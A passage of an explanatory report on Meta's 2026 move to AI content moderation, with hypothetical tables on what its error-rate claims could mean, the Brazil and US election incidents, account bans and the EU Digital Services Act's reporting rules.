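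Meta's new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its older ones handled about 80 languages. A model that covers a language doesn't necessarily judge posts in it well. GPT-4o mini, for example, can read Arabic, but it wrongly flagged most of the harmless Arabic memes when prompted in Arabic.

### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta's main evidence for the change is a comparison with people. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement that its newer systems find 10% more actual violations and, on average, "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content".

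The statement doesn't define "mistake", and the definition matters a lot. In a hypothetical test set with 12,000 violations, human reviewers remove 10,000 posts, of which 9,000 are violations and 1,000 are harmless. The language model finds 10% more violations, or 9,900. The table shows how many harmless posts it removes under three readings of the 13%.

| What counts as a mistake | Harmless posts removed by people | Harmless posts removed by the model | Change |
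|---|---|---|---|
| Each harmless post removed | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |
| The share of removals that are wrong | 1,000 | 943 | −6% |
| Each harmless post removed and each violation missed | 1,000 | 1,380 | +38% |

On the third reading, the model makes fewer mistakes in total because it misses 2,100 violations where people missed 3,000, but it removes more harmless posts than they did. Meta's phrase "when enforcing" fits the first two readings better, so wrongful removals probably fell in its tests, though it is less clear by how much.

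The other number puts an upper limit on the share of violations that human reviewers found. If the model found 10% more violations than they did in the same set of posts, the reviewers found at most about 91%, because the model can't have found more than 100%. They may have found far fewer, since an improvement from 50% to 55% is also a 10% increase.

Someone also has to decide which removals were mistakes. Meta says it compares its AI systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. They probably know the rules better than ordinary moderators, but their answers count as correct even when they misread a post. If the two reviewers in the Adderall case had set the standard, Meta would have counted the classifier's correct decision as a mistake. A model trained and tested on the Chicago students' labels could also have scored well without learning which hand signs are insults.

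Prevalence estimates could become more circular once AI tools also help to produce them. If similar models remove posts and label the samples, a threat that both misclassify as harmless will stay online and be missing from the estimate. Regular checks by people who know the dialect used in the posts would catch this, provided they label posts without seeing the model's answer.

The averages can also hide a loss for particular users. Suppose reviewers judge 90,000 posts in widely used languages and 10,000 in less widely used ones, and misjudge 10% of each group.

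| Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 in widely used languages | 9,000 | 7,200 | −20% |
| 10,000 in other languages | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,700 | −13% |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but its error rate in the smaller languages rises from 10% to 15%. Meta's results for sexual solicitation suggest that its gains are uneven. If the fall of over 60% in that category is comparable with the average of 13%, other categories must have improved by much less, and some may have got worse.

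Neither the March announcement nor the later statement gives results by language, dialect or group. Shortly after the announcement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, urged Meta to publish its test results so that the public could see how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones". They expected benefits including fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in languages with little training data, and less exposure of human reviewers to disturbing material. But they warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may not keep up with a sudden crisis.

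They were also uneasy about language models effectively deciding what people may say. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a gap between platforms' rule-based policies and the way AI enforces them. The models' poor results on exceptions in *RuleSafe-VL* fit this concern.

The Oversight Board's first evaluation of language models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (July 2026), found that some widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board tested what the models write, and a model that avoids criticising a government won't necessarily flag a user who does. Researchers could test for this by giving a model the same harsh but permitted post about the leaders of different countries and comparing how often it recommends removal.

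### What employees and banned users describe

In November 2026 Meta employees told The Guardian that the shift to AI was causing mistakes. According to Dupré's summary of their accounts, the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up. The employees also said that some teams had lost half their staff, and one who tried to contact colleagues about a problem found that those colleagues' teams no longer existed. They said people who lose a post or an account by mistake now find it harder to get help, even if they know someone at Meta.

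These employees can see problems that outsiders can't, but they presumably hear about failures much more often than correct decisions, and they gave no error rates. Their accounts and Meta's average could both be true if the new systems did better on most posts but worse on difficult ones, or on posts in some languages, as in the example above. Meta replied that everyone is subject to the same rules and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation are "baseless". This answers a charge of deliberate bias but doesn't address whether the software makes more mistakes in some languages.

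In May 2026 Meta announced 8,000 layoffs, some of them in the teams that deal with hate speech, incitement and harassment. In *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, APC expects users in the Global South to suffer most, because moderation failures there have led to violence before. APC also cites X, where several groups reported a rise in abuse after similar cuts, but it has no measurements of Meta's moderation after the layoffs.

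*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Some of the rise may be because more people know where to report a takedown, and the counts don't separate mistaken takedowns from correct ones.

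Losing an account is much worse than losing a post. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Oversight Board member McConnell points out that people can lose their livelihood, contacts and all their photos. He says Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for legitimate reasons. Even a tiny error rate would therefore affect a great many people.

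A difference in error rates between groups can look small for single posts but lead to a much larger difference in account penalties. Meta adds a strike to an account for many violations, and the penalties grow as strikes accumulate over a year. Meta states on one page that a Facebook user can lose the ability to post for 30 days after ten strikes, and on another that the threshold is five. If a user writes 3,000 harmless posts and comments a year, and Meta wrongly removes 0.1% of them and gives a strike each time, the user gets three strikes in an average year and has about a 0.1% chance of reaching ten. If the false positive rate is three times as high for the user's dialect, the average is nine strikes and the chance of reaching ten is about 41%. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent and no appeal succeeds. They also assume a strike for every removal, although Meta doesn't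 always give one.

In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about a disabled account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), and upheld the ban. The account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta's staff found these threats only on a second review, after the journalist had complained to employees she knew. A classifier that combines image and text should suit such posts, since the threat was in the picture, but the Board doesn't say whether any software had scored them. The case does show that an account can collect many strikes for lesser violations while its most dangerous posts stay up.

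More than 750 public comments on the case described the opposite problem. Many people said Meta had disabled their accounts for child sexual exploitation when they had never posted such material. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts and broken the rules. Many believed software had made the decision and also rejected their appeal. The commenters chose to write in, so we can't calculate an error rate from their number, and the Oversight Board did not check their individual claims in this decision. But the Board has received similar complaints since 2020, so the problem is older than the new AI systems.

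Meta says that people play a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users can often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI. Both can be true if people make the final decisions but many users' appeals never reach them. Figures on how many appeals reach a person, and how many of those succeed, would show how large a role people play.

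The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, but it set out principles for all platforms. Platforms should tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, let them explain their appeals in writing, and have humans review borderline cases. The 2018 experiment with the text box for appeals gives reason to doubt that written explanations alone will help much. But an explanation may be the only way for users to report that a stranger took over their account, because the posts did break the rules.

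### The election incidents of autumn 2026, by cause

In September and October 2026, political accounts in Brazil and the United States lost access to parts of Meta's platforms, and Meta mostly blamed automated systems. The cases had different causes, and several are still unexplained, though news reports often treated them as failures of AI moderation.

| Incident | Explanation | Kind of system |
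|---|---|---|
| The Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, goes offline on 17 October | Meta first blamed very frequent posting, then an AI tool reading profiles and posts | Spam or network security |
| Ad accounts linked to Brazil's President Lula face restrictions | Meta had applied its fraud rules, according to the Oversight Board | Advertising and fraud checks |
| Comments insulting Lula's opponent appear as praise | Translation error | Machine translation |
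| Meta limits sharing of some of Lula's posts, according to his campaign | Meta blamed technical errors | Unknown |
| An Instagram profile critical of Lula's opponent disappears, then returns | Not established | Unknown |

Meta shut down the No Kings account at about 1:30 p.m., at the height of a day of protests that encouraged early voting. The account was back after about 90 minutes, but the organisers couldn't post until after 5 p.m. (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). That evening Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that posting, sharing or commenting very frequently can trigger automated systems. The next day, according to Wallace, Stone said that network security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles and posts. The change in explanation is a reason to be careful with both. Under either explanation,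 the system reacted to the account's behaviour and not to the content of its posts, so the incident is little evidence about classifiers that judge images and text.

The translation error is also separate from moderation, because the complaint was about what readers saw. Users had written "Flávio futuro presidiário", meaning that Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, would go to prison. Meta's automatic translation turned this into "future president". If a moderation system translated posts before judging them, such an error could affect its decisions, as translation errors did with the Arabic and Bengali memes.

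The removal of the Instagram profile is the case most likely to involve a judgement about content. Martins (2026), in *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions*, reports that Meta took down *Revelando Brasil* a day after the profile published a popular video about alleged links between Bolsonaro and political scandals. Software may have misjudged the video, Bolsonaro's supporters may have reported it in large numbers, or the timing may be a coincidence. On the same day, Meta stopped Lula's campaign page from running political ads, saying that "some of its activities" broke the rules but not which ones. It later reversed both decisions.

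Lula's campaign took Meta to Brazil's electoral court, accusing it of favouring Bolsonaro. Dias (2026) wrote in *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil's Runoff Presidential Election* that bans and reduced reach appeared to affect Lula and his supporters disproportionately. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported on internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced more restrictions than Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally, and Bolsonaro's campaign later said it had been treated unfairly too. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a daily fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000). Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of the valid votes. By early November, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

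The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors differed between the candidates, and that this undermined Meta's explanation that technical faults had caused them. The argument holds for a purely random fault, which should affect both campaigns about equally if they post and advertise equally often. But a technical fault can also affect one campaign more without anyone intending it. For example, a fraud filter that reacts to sudden increases in spending would mostly catch whichever campaign was spending faster. To tell these explanations apart, the court would need to know how many harmless posts and ads each campaign submitted, how many Meta restricted, and which system acted each time. The prosecutors said that Meta had not fully explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate.

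On 20 October the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on both countries. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that the Board said Meta's safeguards against mistakes should have caught the No Kings error. The Board also asked why the accounts weren't in Cross-Check, Meta's programme of extra human review for prominent accounts, and said that specialists should have handled the action against Lula's ad accounts. Wallace reports that Meta promised the Brazilian court that if software restricted a presidential campaign's ad account, a person would check the decision within two hours. That check could help regardless of which system imposed the restriction, but the promise doesn't cover other groups, such as a small group of volunteers that loses its page on election day.

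An outside test in Brazil looked for the opposite error, harmful content that passes review. For Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026), researchers submitted 15 ads in Portuguese that contained election disinformation to Facebook, and made sure that none went live. Facebook accepted eight and held the other seven to verify the advertiser's identity because they seemed political, so it rejected none for disinformation. The test was small and covered only ads, which Meta reviews before publication. It also included no truthful political ads for comparison, so it can't show whether a stricter filter would have blocked those too.

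### What European law requires platforms to publish

Most of the figures above are public because Meta chose to release them, but the European Union's Digital Services Act makes some reporting compulsory. Article 15 requires companies that moderate content to describe their automated systems and publish indicators of those systems' accuracy and possible rate of error. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down these indicators by official EU language. Meta moved its worldwide reports to a six-month schedule in 2026 to match.

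Meta's global precision figure and its comparison with human reviewers are not broken down by language. But the Act does not define an error, and reasonable definitions can give very different rates. In an invented example, a platform automatically removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages, and 1,000 of the removals in each are mistakes. In language A, 200 people appeal the removal of harmless posts, and 450 appeal the removal of posts that broke the rules. Reviewers restore 150 of the harmless posts and none of the others. In language B, people appeal a fifth as often, perhaps because the appeal form is badly translated.

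| Definition of the error rate | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes among removals, from a carefully checked sample | 10% | 10% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all automatic removals | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all appeals | 23% | 23% |

Under the second definition, the platform seems five times as accurate in language B, but only because people have a harder time complaining in that language. Two platforms' published error rates are comparable only if both use the same definition, since a company that reports 1.5% may be making as many mistakes as one that reports 10%.

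The same problem appears outside Europe. Meta's precision figure covers only the content it removed from Facebook and Instagram, not the violations it left online. Bluesky's own system had perfect precision in the researchers' random sample, but it made only about three flags and missed nearly nine in ten of the unsafe posts. These figures are not enough to rank the three platforms.

A single rate for all automated removals can also mix easy and hard decisions. If 90% of automated removals are copies of posts in a matching bank, with a precision of 99%, and 10% are decisions by a classifier with a precision of 60%, the combined precision is about 95%. That figure would give little information to a user whose joke the classifier removed by mistake.

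The Act's list of languages also leaves out many of the people in the cases above. Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi and Turkish are not official EU languages, though many people in Europe post in them. English is on the list, but African American English and British slang count as English, so a platform can publish a low error rate for English while often misreading some of the people who use it. The duty to report accuracy covers only automated systems, so the reports can't show whether replacing human reviewers with language models has reduced mistakes.

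European users have rights that go further than Meta's general promises. When a platform removes a post or disables an account, it must give reasons and say whether it used automation. If the user complains about this, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act bars the platform from deciding the complaint by automated means alone. An appeals process run only by a language model would therefore be illegal in the EU, while elsewhere the Oversight Board can only advise against one.

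Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company meets each of its duties, including the duty to report error indicators. A company could pass that part with an error rate based on successful appeals, because the auditor checks whether it complied with the law, not whether its classifier treats dialects equally. Article 40 may be more useful for checking that, because it lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks such as discrimination. They could ask for a random sample of removed posts and of posts that stayed online, with the classifier scores and appeal results, and have speakers of the relevant dialects label the posts without seeing the platform's decisions.
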